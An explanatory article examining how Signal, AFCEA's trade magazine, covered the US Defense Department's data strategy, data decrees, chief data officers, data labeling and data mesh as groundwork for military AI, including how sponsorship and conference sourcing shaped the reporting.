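# Signal magazine's coverage of US military data strategy as groundwork for AI

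## What is Signal, and why does it write about military data?

Signal is a monthly magazine and news site about communications and information technology in the US military and intelligence services. Its publisher is AFCEA International, an association whose members include military officers, civil servants and the companies that sell them technology. Since 2020, Signal has covered the Defense Department's effort to organize its data. (The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) That effort includes a department-wide Data Strategy from 2020, data rules from 2021, and the chief data officers who had to carry them out. Much of the coverage presents this work as groundwork for artificial intelligence, and some of it describes poor data as the main barrier to military AI. How well the articles support that claim depends partly on how Signal's staff produced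 them.

### AFCEA and its magazine

Army signal officers and industry leaders founded AFCEA in May 1946 as the Army Signal Association. According to AFCEA's own history, the founders included Maj. Gen. Harry Ingles, the film producer Darryl Zanuck, and David Sarnoff of the electronics company RCA, who had served as a brigadier general in the Second World War. They wanted government and industry to keep talking in peacetime so that communications would work in wartime. The association became the Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association in 1954 and shortened its name to AFCEA International in 2018.

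AFCEA now counts 30,000 individual members, 1,700 corporate members and 140 chapters. It is a 501(c)(6) nonprofit, the US tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. More than 70 percent of the corporate members are small businesses, according to AFCEA's membership brochure. According to AFCEA's *Corporate Benefits*, a company's dues buy the chance to hear "directly from government customers" and to learn about "future procurement opportunities". Membership material from AFCEA (2025) also lists "brand exposure to key government buyers".

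Companies meet those buyers mainly at events. AFCEA's headquarters runs more than 20 conferences, according to its 70th-anniversary history, and many chapters hold their own. AFCEA's *2026 Media Planner* (2026), a brochure for advertisers, lists 10,449 attendees at the naval conference WEST in 2025, 44 percent of them from the military or government. TechNet Cyber drew 4,151 people that year, with 22 percent from the military or government and 39 percent from academia. Officials who speak at these conferences usually address an audience mostly from outside government, including many people from suppliers.

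Signal has been published since September 1946. AFCEA's *About SIGNAL* calls it the association's official publication and describes an in-house staff of trained journalists who follow "journalistic ethics". AFCEA's staff page lists one reporter who covers the Army and land warfare and another who covers the Air Force, the Space Force and cyber. According to AFCEA's *SIGNAL Media Information*, members receive the magazine free, and nonmembers in the United States pay $59 a year for the print edition. Average circulation in fiscal 2025 was 33,500. In a 2020 survey of members and subscribers, which AFCEA still uses to sell advertising, nearly two-thirds of the audience took part in buying decisions, and a fifth were evaluating or buying AI products.

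Besides advertisements, companies can buy articles in the magazine. A two-page feature costs $16,500, and the company chooses the topic and provides experts for the writer to interview. Firms with 50 or fewer employees can buy one page for $5,000. According to AFCEA's *Sponsored Content*, successful material of this kind "increases or creates demand for a product or service". AFCEA reserves the right to reject anything false or misleading. Its *Writers Guidelines* require unpaid guest articles to be non-commercial, and editors are likely to class a piece that praises a single product as sponsored.

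In the examples below, labels separate sponsored text from editorial text, though the two can sit close together. The headline of AFCEA's *Turning Data Into a Strategic Asset for the Warfighter* begins with the word "Sponsored", and the second paragraph recommends a Hitachi data platform, though the piece at first reads like an article on data strategy. AFCEA's *Technet Augusta 2023 Coverage* (2023) lists eight news headlines, including "Army Rethinks Data Creation", above a block marked as sponsor content from a cybersecurity company. One vice president oversees both editorial and advertising.

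This background helps explain why Signal writes about data management, though it doesn't show that any particular news story is slanted. Most readers would find the topic dry, but it is close to the centre of the work of Signal's audience, which is made up of officials with data problems and companies that sell data products.

### From the conference to the page

Signal is the official publication of AFCEA, and much of its reporting starts at AFCEA's own events. AFCEA's *Clearing the Pathway for AI Cultivation* (2026) is typical. In it, three officials each describe one obstacle to military AI: networks, data and "the human element". Lt. Col. Andy Ziskin, a data scientist at the Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center, raised the data problem during a panel at a chapter event in McLean, Virginia. Of the things the Army would like to model, he said, "in many cases, the data doesn't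 exist". The article gives no figures and includes no outside expert who might have disagreed. Other pieces start from a press release. For example, Seffers's *Defense Department Publishes Data Strategy* summarises the department's announcement of the 2020 strategy.

AFCEA's *Army Seeks Tools To Tame Data Deluge* (2020), which covers the 2020 Army Signal Conference, shows the supplier's part in the process more clearly. The conference ran online from July 14 to 16 with the theme "The Ammunition of the Future Fight", and AFCEA's announcement (2020) invited the Army's information technology leadership and "supporting industry". The article opens with lines from the 1992 film *Sneakers* about a war over information, then attributes its content to unnamed "Army leaders".

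According to the article, the Army cannot reliably find its data, get it to the people who need it, or protect it on the way. It therefore asked industry for a way to identify, tag and register all its authoritative data (the version it treats as the official source) so that users anywhere in the service could find it. It also wanted to tie each user's credentials to the data sets that person may open. Its other requests were for an auditing tool to inventory and safeguard data at every level, and an automated tagging method that uses AI to help and humans to verify the results.

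Most of this came from a set of problem statements, not a speech. The Army had written them before the conference for companies to answer, and a booklet from AFCEA (2020) reproduces them. The article follows their wording closely, including the request for an "aggressive accountability and auditing tool". Companies sent in 95 proposals, including ones from the contractor CACI and the software firm Splunk. AFCEA's Technology Committee reviewed them, and eight won a place on the programme. The association did the same that year for another conference, TechNet Augusta, and received more than 60 proposals, according to AFCEA's *2020 Solutions Showcase* (2020).

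The article is noticeably milder than the booklet. It describes data security as a constant struggle for all large organisations, including the Army. In the booklet, the Army wrote that it lacked an effective method of access control for all levels, and that some data was "basically overlooked or weakly filtered and protected". The article also leaves out the booklet's passage on "dirty data" influencing decisions, and it seems to reverse a request about AI. The Army asked for help to establish cloud and data ecosystems that would be ready for AI and machine learning, but the article describes methods that use AI to establish the ecosystems. Someone who read only the article would think of AI as a tool for tidying data and miss that the Army also wanted the data tidied so that AI could use it.

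Officials gave speeches at the event, and other outlets covered them. The U.S. Army's *Leaders see data as ammunition in future warfare* (2020) quotes Undersecretary James McPherson calling data "a strategic asset of the Army". Lt. Gen. Bruce Crawford, the Army's chief information officer, wanted data to reach any weapon or command post in near real time and called this "a monumental lift". *Better Data Management Can Win Wars* (2020), from the Association of the United States Army, a separate membership body, highlights the workforce. In it, Crawford describes a plan to retrain about 1,000 civilian technology staff by 2023, with the first 100 under way. AFCEA's *Agenda* (2020) lists two hours at the start of the first day for visiting exhibitors and viewing companies' presentations. Susan Lawrence, a retired Army lieutenant general then at Accenture's federal business, moderated the afternoon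 panel. She was AFCEA's president by the start of 2026.

Reporting of this kind is good evidence of what officials said and wanted to buy, but much weaker evidence that anything worked. The booklet confirms most of what the Data Deluge article says about officials' statements and plans, and a written request to industry is a fairly serious statement of need, since companies spend money answering it. But the article cannot show whether the Army bought any of the eight selected products, or whether a soldier found data faster a year later. Answering those questions would require contracts, audits or test results. The same caution applies to good news. A headline in AFCEA's *TechNet Augusta 2026 Coverage* (2026) reads "The U.S. Army's Next Generation Command and Control Is 'Ready,' Leader Says", and the reporter could vouch that the leader said this, but not that the system was ready.

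### What AI needs the data for

To build a program that marks vehicles in drone images, for example, developers first train a model. They collect many images that people have already labeled with the right answers ("tank", "truck", "no vehicle"), and software adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output matches the labels. Next, they test the model on images that were not in the training set and count its mistakes. Once in service, the model receives live images, along with details such as where and when the drone took each one, and analysts act on its output. Each stage needs its own data, and the same fault in the data causes different problems at each stage.

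| | Missing data | Mislabeled data | Outdated data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | With no images of tanks in snow, the model overlooks them in winter | With trucks marked as tanks, the model learns to call trucks tanks | With images of older vehicles only, the model misses a new type |
| Testing | With no snow in the test set, a good score hides the weakness | With errors in the answer key, right answers count as wrong and some wrong ones as right | The score describes conditions that have since changed |
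| Live use | The image never arrives, or arrives in a format the program cannot read, and the tank goes unreported | With the wrong coordinates on the image, a correct identification lands in the wrong place on the map | The program finds a tank that drove away an hour ago |

Faults in the test data are easy to overlook because nothing visibly breaks. In an invented example, a model finds 95 of every 100 tanks on open ground but only 20 of every 100 in snow. On a test set without snow, it scores 95 percent. In a winter campaign where half the tanks are in snow, it will find about 58 in every 100. Errors in the answer key also distort the score. If 10 answers in 100 are wrong, a flawless model scores 90 percent.

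Ziskin's remark in McLean was about missing data, which someone has to collect because reorganising existing data won't supply it. Mislabeled and outdated data need other remedies, so "bad data" is an imprecise diagnosis. Data needs also vary by model. A model already trained on a huge general collection of images may need few or no new labeled examples to recognise a tank. It still needs a reliable test set, and live images that arrive on time with the right coordinates.

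### Separate systems, formats and owners

Complaints about the department's data predate its 2020 strategy. When the Pentagon failed its first audit in 2018, the audit report highlighted poor data quality in existing systems, according to the Army's problem statements. In November 2019 the Army issued its own Data Plan, which called for data to be visible, accessible, understandable, trusted, interoperable and secure. The problem statements, which date from early 2020, months before the department-wide strategy, describe how far the Army was from that goal.

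According to the Army, having data in "disparate, isolated" sources slowed decisions and prevented it from using cloud services, including AI and machine learning tools. Some systems produced data that only the same manufacturer's platforms could read, and where data could move, its quality was uncertain. Much of it was unstructured (documents, slides, audio, video and images), with no fixed fields for a computer to search. The Army also worried that people would forget what a file contained if nobody described it when the data was fresh. These problems were harder to fix because of how ownership worked. The Army developed and maintained its applications in a "highly distributed manner", and according to AFCEA's booklet, the owners of applications and data had been reluctant to move them to the cloud in bulk, citing technical limits, money, other priorities and perceived risk.

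In the drone program, for example, one unit might hold the video in a manufacturer's own format, while an intelligence office holds the list of vehicles that appear in it. A third office may have better images of the same vehicles but no way to tell anyone about them. Before training can start, a developer has to find all three collections, get permission from each owner, convert the files, and work out whether "tank" in one list means the same as "armored vehicle" in another. Companies could sell the Army software to convert formats and apply tags, but only the leaders of the Army or the department could make the owners share their data.

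## What did the 2020 strategy and the 2021 decrees require, and who had to carry them out?

The department's leaders tried to do so with two documents. The Data Strategy, published in October 2020, described what usable data would look like across the department. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks added five rules, the "data decrees", in a May 2021 memo. Much of the work fell to chief data officers (CDOs), who are responsible for an organisation's data policy, standards and sharing. Few parts of the department had had a CDO for long, and the most senior CDO's office moved three times between 2020 and 2025.

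### The 2020 Data Strategy

The strategy describes problems similar to those the Army identified. Commanders and officials could not get trusted data in time, people had to bridge gaps between systems by hand, and the workforce lacked data skills. AI appears in the foreword, not in this problem statement. David Norquist, Hicks's predecessor, wrote there that AI was one of several technologies, along with automation and 5G devices, that would succeed only with a secure supply of data.

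The Department of Defense's *Executive Summary* of the strategy lists three areas where work would start: joint all-domain operations (coordinated fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace), decision support for senior leaders, and business analytics (in areas such as budgets, inventory and personnel). It also names four "essential capabilities" that all the goals depend on: architecture, standards, governance, and talent and culture.

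Eight principles guide the strategy's goals. Data is a strategic asset that must be used ethically and be fit for its purpose. Staff should capture data electronically and tag it as soon as it is created. Each body of data needs stewards to set policy, custodians to enforce it and managers to maintain daily quality. Data should be shared unless law, policy, security, privacy or ethics prevents it. The compliance principle has the most force, because a system must follow data policy to be allowed to operate, and its compliance is a factor in future funding.

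The remaining principle concerns data for AI training. The strategy defines "training-quality datasets" as pieces of information with the labels used to build models, and predicts that these datasets and the models will increasingly be the department's "most valuable digital assets". People across the department should therefore be able to find them, but a rival who compromised them would gain an advantage, so the department's CDO was to create a governance framework offering "protected visibility and responsible brokerage".

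The strategy doesn't explain that phrase. On a plausible reading, a developer could learn that a labeled set of tank images exists and who holds it, then apply to an intermediary for access without having seen the images. The principle has no deadline, doesn't assign anyone to label data or check the labels, and leaves out the separate data developers need to test a model. It is fairly weak evidence that poor data is the main barrier to military AI, because the strategy treats good data as necessary for AI but doesn't rank it against other obstacles such as networks, computing power or staff.

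### One dataset, seven goals

The seven goals are for data to be visible, accessible, understandable, linked, trustworthy, interoperable and secure, or VAULTIS for short. All seven had appeared in earlier Air Force and Army lists. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Chief Data Office hosts inaugural workshop*, the Air Force was already using "VAULT" for the first five in April 2018. The Army's 2019 plan lacked "linked" but had "interoperable" and "secure".

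Suppose the Army wants a model to predict when a helicopter's gearbox will fail. The obvious source of data is mechanics' repair records.

| Goal | Meaning in the strategy | Helicopter maintenance records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible | Users can locate the data | A catalogue shows that the records exist, where they are and which office is responsible |
| Accessible | Users can retrieve it | The developer's software fetches the records through a documented interface, so nobody has to email spreadsheets |
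| Understandable | Users can find descriptions of its content and context | A data dictionary explains that the code "R" means "removed", not "repaired" |
| Linked | Users can connect related data | Each gearbox has a unique identifier, so the developer can match its repairs to its flight hours |
| Trustworthy | Users can be confident in it | Each record carries its history, and quality checks catch repairs dated before the helicopter was built |
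| Interoperable | Producers and users share a representation and understanding of it | Navy records for the same gearbox can join the Army's without losing detail |
| Secure | Unauthorised people cannot use or alter it | Only approved users can open the records, and stewards check whether the combined file reveals how many helicopters are fit to fly |

Records that met all seven goals would save the developer a lot of time but still might not be enough to train the model. If only a dozen gearboxes have ever failed, the model has few examples of failure to learn from, the same kind of gap Ziskin described in McLean. If "removed" covers both broken gearboxes and ones that mechanics replaced on schedule, an expert has to mark the real failures in the file.

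The strategy lists 34 objectives that would show the department was making progress, such as a catalogue entry for every data source. None has a date or a numerical target. The department's components (the services, commands and agencies) were to write their own measurable plans, and a council of chief data officers would supply common measures.

### What Signal's readers learned

Seffers's article summarizes the department's press release in four short paragraphs. HSToday's *Defense Department Issues New Data Strategy* opens with nearly identical sentences, so both outlets evidently kept the release's wording. Seffers's article stresses data as a resource for gaining advantage in battle and names all seven goals. It quotes Dana Deasy, then the department's chief information officer (CIO), calling data "the ammunition in the Digital Modernization Strategy", and describes a plan to bring more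 commands and agencies into the department's data council.

The Signal article leaves out the problem statement, the three focus areas, the eight principles, the four capabilities and the link between compliance and funding. It also doesn't mention AI, so readers would not have learned from this article alone that the strategy had anything to do with training AI systems.

The article also blurs the strategy's central idea by saying that the department must give information systems the same priority as weapon systems. Under the strategy, leaders must treat data itself as a weapon system, and "data-centric" means that data is a permanent asset, separate from the systems that hold it. A department could spend heavily on information systems and still leave its data locked inside each of them, as the Army's was.

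### The five decrees

Hicks's memo, the Department of Defense's *Creating Data Advantage* (2021), is dated May 5, 2021. It went to the Pentagon's senior leaders, the heads of agencies and the commanders of the combatant commands, which run military operations by region or function. These are the five decrees, with what each adds to the strategy:

1. Maximise data sharing and the rights to use data, because all the department's data is "an enterprise resource". The strategy had already made sharing the default. The reference to rights is new and probably concerns contracts, since a manufacturer that keeps the rights to its equipment's data can limit what the military does with it.
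2. Publish data assets in the department's federated catalogue, which combines the listings of many separate owners, along with common specifications for connecting to them. The strategy called for catalogues in general, while the decree names the one where every owner's data must appear.
3. Use automated interfaces that outside programs can reach and machines can read, built on industry-standard, non-proprietary technology. The strategy recommended industry standards "wherever practical", and the decree drops that qualification.
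4. Store data so that it does not depend on particular hardware or software. In the strategy, this idea appears mainly in a footnote defining "data-centric". The decree makes it a rule.
5. Follow industry best practice for authentication, access, encryption, monitoring and protection. This decree adds the least, since the strategy's own security goal has eight objectives, several of them more specific.

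The decrees contain nothing about labels or training data. The memo mentions AI only in the name of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which was to help the CDO spread proven data tools for joint operations. The decrees would help AI development indirectly, because the developer in the drone example would spend less time finding and converting data.

The memo also changed the department's approach. The strategy's objectives had included a common syntax for each type of data and a comprehensive data dictionary. David Spirk, the department's CDO at the time, who helped write the decrees, told the trade site FedScoop that the department had pursued common formats and standards for decades "to no avail". According to FedScoop's *DOD No. 2 issues new ‘Data Decrees’ for military*, organisations would now keep data sets tailored to their own work, provided that others could still use them.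 This is easier for data owners but leaves more translation to whoever combines the data, because two offices may mean different things by "tank" even if both publish their interfaces.

Under the memo, Spirk, as CDO, was to have access to all of the department's data and oversee the strategy. He would also "facilitate the adjudication" of disputes over sharing data, which sounds weaker than deciding them. The memo made Advana the single authoritative data and analytics platform for the secretary, the deputy secretary and their senior staff. Anyone wanting to use a different platform needed approval from both the department's CDO and the CDO of their own component.

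The deadlines were for reports to Hicks, and none of the decrees had a date for compliance. A status update was due by June 15. By July 1 she wanted options for adopting data tools faster, a plan with milestones for closing known gaps, and a final report on whether the CDO should become independent of the CIO. A review of existing data platforms, aimed at replacing those that did not follow open standards, was due on September 1, and a study of the department's data skills was due on October 1.

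Searches turned up no Signal article about the memo, but the magazine did report on Advana, a platform the memo promoted. In AFCEA's *Use of the Department of Defense’s ADVANA Platform Takes Root*, Maj. Gen. John Phillips of US European Command described an effort to expand its use there. That is evidence of interest in the platform, but it doesn't show whether owners were obeying the decrees.

### The first chief data officers

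The services had chief data officers before the department did. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the Army created a data office in 2009, and Maj. Gen. Kim Crider became the Air Force's first chief data officer. Spirk was chief data officer at Special Operations Command, which he believed was the first combatant command to have one.

AFCEA's *Conlin Appointed First Chief Data Officer for DOD* (2018), a one-sentence notice in Signal, announced the department's own chief data officer on November 6, 2018, about eleven weeks after a department spokesperson had confirmed the appointment to another outlet. Federal Times' *DoD names first chief data officer* (2018) gives details missing from Signal's notice. Michael Conlin, who came from the technology industry, worked for the chief management officer, and his job was to extract and analyse business data to support reform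 and audit recommendations. The job description did not include preparing data for weapons or AI.

DOD News, the department's own news service, later called Spirk "the first chief data officer for the department" (Garamone, 2022, *DOD's chief data officer discusses 'data-centric' future*). Signal's account that Conlin was first is better supported, since the spokesperson's confirmation dates from 2018. An earlier DOD News article shows how the confusion could have arisen. *DOD's Chief Data Officer Aims to Deliver Data Reform* (Vergun, 2020) reported that Congress had ordered the CDO's functions to move from the chief management officer (CMO) to the CIO, and that Spirk would lead "the new CDO organization". In January 2022, Spirk told reporters he had been asked to "establish the CDO, move it out of the CMO" and focus it on joint warfighting (Defense Writers Group, 2022, *Cyber Media Forum*).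 He was the first to run the post from the CIO's office with a military purpose.

Signal covered the Navy at much greater length. Tom Sasala, who had headed the Army's data office, became the Navy Department's CDO in 2019, after Congress required the military departments to create the position. In AFCEA's *The Navy Takes the Helm in Data Management*, Sasala describes sorting data into 12 domains, such as medical, legal and acquisition, instead of by system or organisation. Each domain has stewards who must improve its data but do not own it. In principle, this directly addressed the problem of owners who would not share their data. Sasala also planned to measure the data's quality, accessibility, timeliness and completeness.

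For AI, Sasala wanted a laboratory-like environment where data scientists could try algorithms on large amounts of raw or partly integrated data, then move the successful ones into regular use. But the office was putting most of its effort into cleaning data, and its priority for the next 12 months was to find, combine and curate data sets. Sasala is the only person the article quotes, and nearly everything it describes was still a plan. But it shows what a CDO's work consisted of, which Seffers's article on the strategy does not.

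The Air Force and Army CDOs appeared with Spirk at an AFCEA event in Washington in September 2020, shortly before the strategy came out. GovCIO Media's *Defense CDO Promises Data Strategy This Month* names them as Eileen Vidrine and Greg Garcia, who was also the Army's deputy CIO. By January 2022, David Markowitz was Army CDO. Spirk told the Defense Writers Group that more than 300 data leaders from across the department took part in the CDO council. Asked what the Army should watch out for, he said it should focus on "data talent, not tools", because vendors spent a lot of time bringing the department new products and few people knew how to use data well.

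### From the CIO's office to the Super Intelligence Office

The report on the CDO's independence led to a larger change than readers of the memo might expect. According to Spirk, the CDO's office wrote the report, and Hicks then had outside companies assess it and draft their own proposals. A few months later Hicks decided to merge several offices, and she signed the order in December 2021. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) took shape in 2022. According to the CDAO's history, it combined the CDO's office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Digital Service (a team of software specialists) and the Advana program, which had belonged to the comptroller.

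The head of the new office was a principal staff assistant, a rank that put data on a level with the department's other main staff functions. Spirk, whose own office was about to be merged into the new one, called this a sign that data was not "a passing fad". The merger also tied data management to AI more firmly than the strategy or the decrees had, since one official was now responsible for both. Signal's notice of a later head, AFCEA's *Plumb Named Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, DoD*, is again one sentence long, so a reader could not have followed the office's changing role from its appointment notices.

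In 2025 the department placed the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering. This looks like a partial retreat from the independence the office had in 2022, but in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), the CDAO's Andrew Mapes said the move sent "strong signals to the department" about AI's priority. By then, the office's staff had turned to seven "pace-setting projects" from the department's January 2026 AI strategy, including GenAI.mil, which gives personnel access to commercial chatbots.

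On November 13, 2026, the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, following a presidential order that federal agencies use that term for AI. Newsroom America's summary of the announcement, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), lists the War Data Platform among the programs the office still supports. Existing programs were to continue without interruption, but it has become harder to find out who is responsible for these programs. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the office's website listed only its head, Cameron Stanley, and Mapes, the principal deputy. Spokespeople did not provide a current organizational chart.

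### Newer strategies

Several parts of the department have since written their own data strategies. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the military's network infrastructure, published one in March 2025 for fiscal years 2025 to 2027. AFCEA's *DISA Releases Newest Two-Year Data Strategy* describes three lines of effort: data architecture and governance, advanced analytics, and a data-centric culture. DISA's plans include an analytics laboratory on the secret network and faster adoption of AI. Unlike Seffers's 2020 article, this one clearly connects the strategy to AI and places it alongside the department's 2023 strategy for data, analytics and AI. But it relies almost entirely on the strategy's text and does not report what DISA achieved under earlier plans.

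The Department of the Air Force (2026) keeps the VAULTIS goals in its strategy and makes the units that know the data best responsible for meeting them, an approach called data mesh. It is also much more candid, describing most of its data as "undiscoverable and inaccessible" because staff have not tagged or catalogued it well enough. It has no self-service catalogue for the whole service and no adequate system for managing data interfaces. Hicks's decrees on cataloguing and interfaces had required similar things five years earlier, and the Air Force had already been using the word VAULT for three years by then.

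The Air Force was describing its own failure, which makes the statement more credible than a supplier's or a conference speaker's would be. It still had some reason to dwell on problems, since an official strategy may help win money to fix them. The strategy gives no percentage for "most", and its list of weaknesses includes an "inability to measure data readiness". The new plan runs into 2031, and its objectives include raising the share of data that authorised users can readily reach, but it gives no starting figure or target. The Department of the Navy also has a new strategy, which covers both data and AI and aims at an "AI-first" fleet.

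The Department of War apparently had not released a department-wide successor to the 2020 strategy by early December 2026. The Air Force, which published its own data strategy on April 20, 2026, listed the department's 2026 Data Strategy as pending. Air Force staff had checked their text against a draft of it.

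## How do data labeling and data mesh work, and what did Signal report about them?

When data can't be found, poor tagging is often the cause, according to the Air Force's 2026 strategy. Tagging and labeling are separate jobs, though officials often use the words interchangeably. Training labels are the correct answers that a model learns from, such as "tank" in the drone program. A security tag is metadata that determines who may see data and how they must handle it. A drone photograph may need both a training label and a security tag.

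| | Training label | Security tag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Example | "Tank", with a box around the vehicle | "Secret, may go to the UK" |
| Purpose | Teaches a model, or tests it | Lets software grant or refuse access |
| Who can supply it | Someone who can recognise the vehicle | The unit that took the picture, or software following that unit's rules |
| Effect of a mistake | The model learns a wrong answer, or its test score misleads | The wrong person sees the image, or the right person can't |

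A service could put a security tag on every image it owns and still have no labeled examples for training a model to find tanks.

### Tagging for access

AFCEA's *Army Rethinks Data Creation* covers a panel at the TechNet Augusta conference in August 2023. Maj. Gen. Jeth Rey, who led the Army's work on its future network, said there that the Army had to change how it creates data. He suggested "an automated capability that tags and labels that data for us" early in the process. Otherwise, he said, "we're going to be having this discussion 10 years from now". The article is about this change in data creation rather than about training data, though the two are easy to confuse.

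Rey was mainly concerned with security. The Army was moving to zero trust, an approach in which software checks every request for access, even from inside the network. One method is attribute-based access control. If a British officer asks for a drone image, the software compares the officer's nationality and clearance with the tag on the image, and opens the file if they match. If the image has no tag, the software can't make the comparison, so it must refuse or pass the decision to a person. That probably explains Rey's remark that organisations make progress on zero trust until "they hit the data". He also linked tagging to the Army's network for sharing information with allies, which he said the Army had been discussing for 12 or 13 years.

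Rey does not discuss training a model in the article. AI comes up only when another panelist, Mark Kitz, says he wants it to help analysts and operators use data. Official zero trust guidance uses tags the same way Rey does. NSA's *Data Pillar*, which reproduces part of the department's framework, has owners list their data and review the risks to it so they can tag and protect it accordingly.

Automated tagging would still help AI developers. A drone's software could tag each new image with the time, place, sensor and classification. A developer could then search for infrared images from winter, see which ones a project may use, and trace where they came from. But these tags don't identify the vehicle in the picture, and older files would still lack them. If the software marks everything "secret" by default to be safe, fewer developers will get the images.

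The Army had asked companies for automated tagging in 2020, three years before Rey's panel. It was still working on the problem in August 2026, when acting chief information officer Gabriele Chiulli listed "how should I tag that data" among the questions facing the service, according to AFCEA's *The Army Positions Its Networks, IT and Schoolhouse for a Complicated Future*.

### How people make training labels

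Developers first choose examples that resemble the images the model will process in service, including difficult ones such as tanks in snow or under trees. Next they write instructions to settle questions that annotators might answer differently, such as whether a burnt-out tank counts as a tank and what to do with a vehicle half hidden by a building. The annotators then mark the images, usually after a trial batch has exposed gaps in the instructions.

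At least some images should go to two annotators who work independently, because their disagreements show where the labels are unreliable. The percentage of images they agree on can make the labels look more reliable than they are, because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose nine images in ten are empty, and each annotator marks nine in ten as empty. Even choosing at random, they would agree on 82 percent of the images (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this. If the annotators actually agree on 94 percent, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. An expert has to settle the disagreements, and the developers may need to rewrite the labeling instructions.

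Labelled data also goes out of date. Russian crews in Ukraine have welded metal sheds over their tanks to protect them from drones, and a model trained on older images may not recognise the modified tanks. Someone must then collect and label new images and test the model again.

Labeling images takes many hours. In a hypothetical project, two annotators each spend 30 seconds on each of 100,000 images. That comes to about 1,670 hours, or roughly 42 forty-hour weeks for one person. If they disagree on 6 percent of the images and an expert spends two minutes on each of those, the project needs another 200 hours. If the annotators also had to draw a box around every vehicle, and each spent three minutes an image, they would need 10,000 hours between them, about five people's work for a year.

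Craig Martell, then head of the CDAO, was referring to this kind of work when he told a Colorado symposium in January 2023, "Machine learning will not save you billets. ML will cost you billets," according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon’s AI chief says data labeling is key*. A billet is a post for one person. Martell said the United States had to "label at scale" to beat China in AI, and described Chinese workers labeling images 10 to 12 hours a day for no pay. The article offers no evidence for this. His point about staffing is sound for the models he was discussing, though a successful model might later save more work than it took to label its data.

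Pretrained models have since weakened the argument. In the invented project, a model already trained on a large general collection could draft labels for 95,000 of the images, and one person could check each in five seconds. Two people would label the other 5,000 from scratch as a test set. The whole job would take about 215 hours instead of 1,670. The test set has to be labeled from scratch because reviewers working quickly tend to accept the suggested labels, so some of the model's mistakes would be counted as correct. Pretrained models are also likely to be weaker on radar images or rare foreign equipment, which seldom appear in public collections, so specialists would have to label more of those by hand.

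Much of the AI in recent Signal coverage doesn't depend on labeled pictures. In AFCEA's *U.S. Army Poised for 30-Month NGC2 Sprint* (2025), Rey describes large language models that would combine intelligence, supply and artillery data for a commander. These models have already had their general training, so they mainly need permission to read the Army's data, which must be current. This makes access a bigger problem than labeling for this kind of AI.

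### Data mesh

Data mesh leaves data with the units that produce it and has them publish it for others under shared rules. The usual way to give software access to many sources is instead to copy their data into one central store, often called a data lake. Zhamak Dehghani, a software consultant, proposed data mesh in 2019, and the Department of Defense has since adopted it. The department's *Data Mesh Reference Architecture*, which the CDAO wrote, is meant to "guide and constrain" the meshes that different parts of the department build.

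A demonstration for US Army Pacific, the Army's headquarters for that region, makes the idea easier to picture. Staff there needed to know whether units had enough ammunition for a mission. According to AFCEA's *Data Product Proposal Yields Strong Results*, they had been collecting the figures from old systems with Excel and mental arithmetic. A mesh would handle the same records according to four principles:

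- Ownership by domain: the logistics staff who produce the ammunition records are responsible for them. NATO's *Domain ownership*, which reproduces the department's definition, has responsibility move "away from the central data team".
- Data as a product: those staff publish the records for other people to use, with a description, a contact, a standard of quality and an interface that software can read.
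- A self-service platform: common tools let the staff publish the records, and let a planner in Hawaii find them, without a team of engineers building each connection.
- Federated governance: the domains agree on a small number of rules for everyone, such as how to identify a type of shell or write a security tag, and each domain decides the rest.

Jennifer Swanson, then the Army's deputy assistant secretary for data, engineering and software, said the Pacific headquarters could now update its figures "in seconds, not days" after some initial preparation. Swanson led the mesh effort and is the only person the Signal article quotes. The article's opening sentence gives the old delay as weeks, but Swanson said days. The article doesn't report how many systems or units took part, or whether the headquarters kept using the product.

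Swanson had explained the choice of a mesh at TechNet Augusta in August 2023. According to AFCEA's *Army Aims for Agile Acquisition*, one reason was that the Army lacked the network capacity to keep copying data into huge lakes. "We will crush the network," Swanson said. Another reason was that a mesh would allow more competition. Any company whose product met the rules could join, and the Army would depend less on a single supplier.

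A central store also has advantages. One team can clean all the data, and an analyst can combine records without waiting for a remote unit to come back online. A mesh needs people in every domain who can maintain a data product, and the Army is short of them. The two approaches can coexist. DVIDS, the military's media service, describes Army Vantage, a platform that centralises data, as part of the move to a mesh.

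A data mesh can reduce the need for custom links between systems. If 20 systems exchange data through links between pairs, they may need as many as 190 links (20 × 19 / 2), and adding one more system could require 20 new ones. With a mesh, the owners publish 20 data products, and a new system adds one. Modern War Institute's *Our Network Can’t Be the First Obstacle in the Fight* counts 17 separate Army battle command systems, which could need up to 136 links between pairs.

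A data mesh reduces the number of connections needed, but data owners must still agree on what their terms mean, as they must under the 2021 decrees. If one unit counts shells already loaded in its vehicles as "on hand" and another counts only those in storage, a program that adds up both data products will give a commander the wrong total.

### The Unified Data Reference Architecture

Swanson's office laid out the Army's version of data mesh in the Unified Data Reference Architecture (UDRA), which gives common rules to the designers of many separate systems. The terms were unsettled at first. In AFCEA's *Army PEOs Weave Data-Centric Future* (2022), officials at TechNet Augusta that August mostly discussed "data fabrics", software layers that bring data from several systems together for users. Karen Saunders, who ran the Army's simulation and training programs, wanted to "stitch in or mesh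 in" one fabric with others. Bailey's *Demystifying data across the force* (2022) reported that by October an Army panel was describing the mesh as a layer on top of the fabrics.

The Army asked industry for comments at the end of that month. In DefenseScoop's *Army to release RFI on new unified data reference architecture plans*, an official had said the request would focus on what counts as a "data product", which was still unsettled even though the architecture is made of data products. The Army had 31 responses by the December 2 deadline. Swanson told C4ISRNET that they were "very positive", though companies hoping to sell to the Army had little reason to criticize its plans. She also proposed measures of success that would be better evidence, including how many products each domain had, how much people used them, and how much network capacity the mesh needed compared with older methods.

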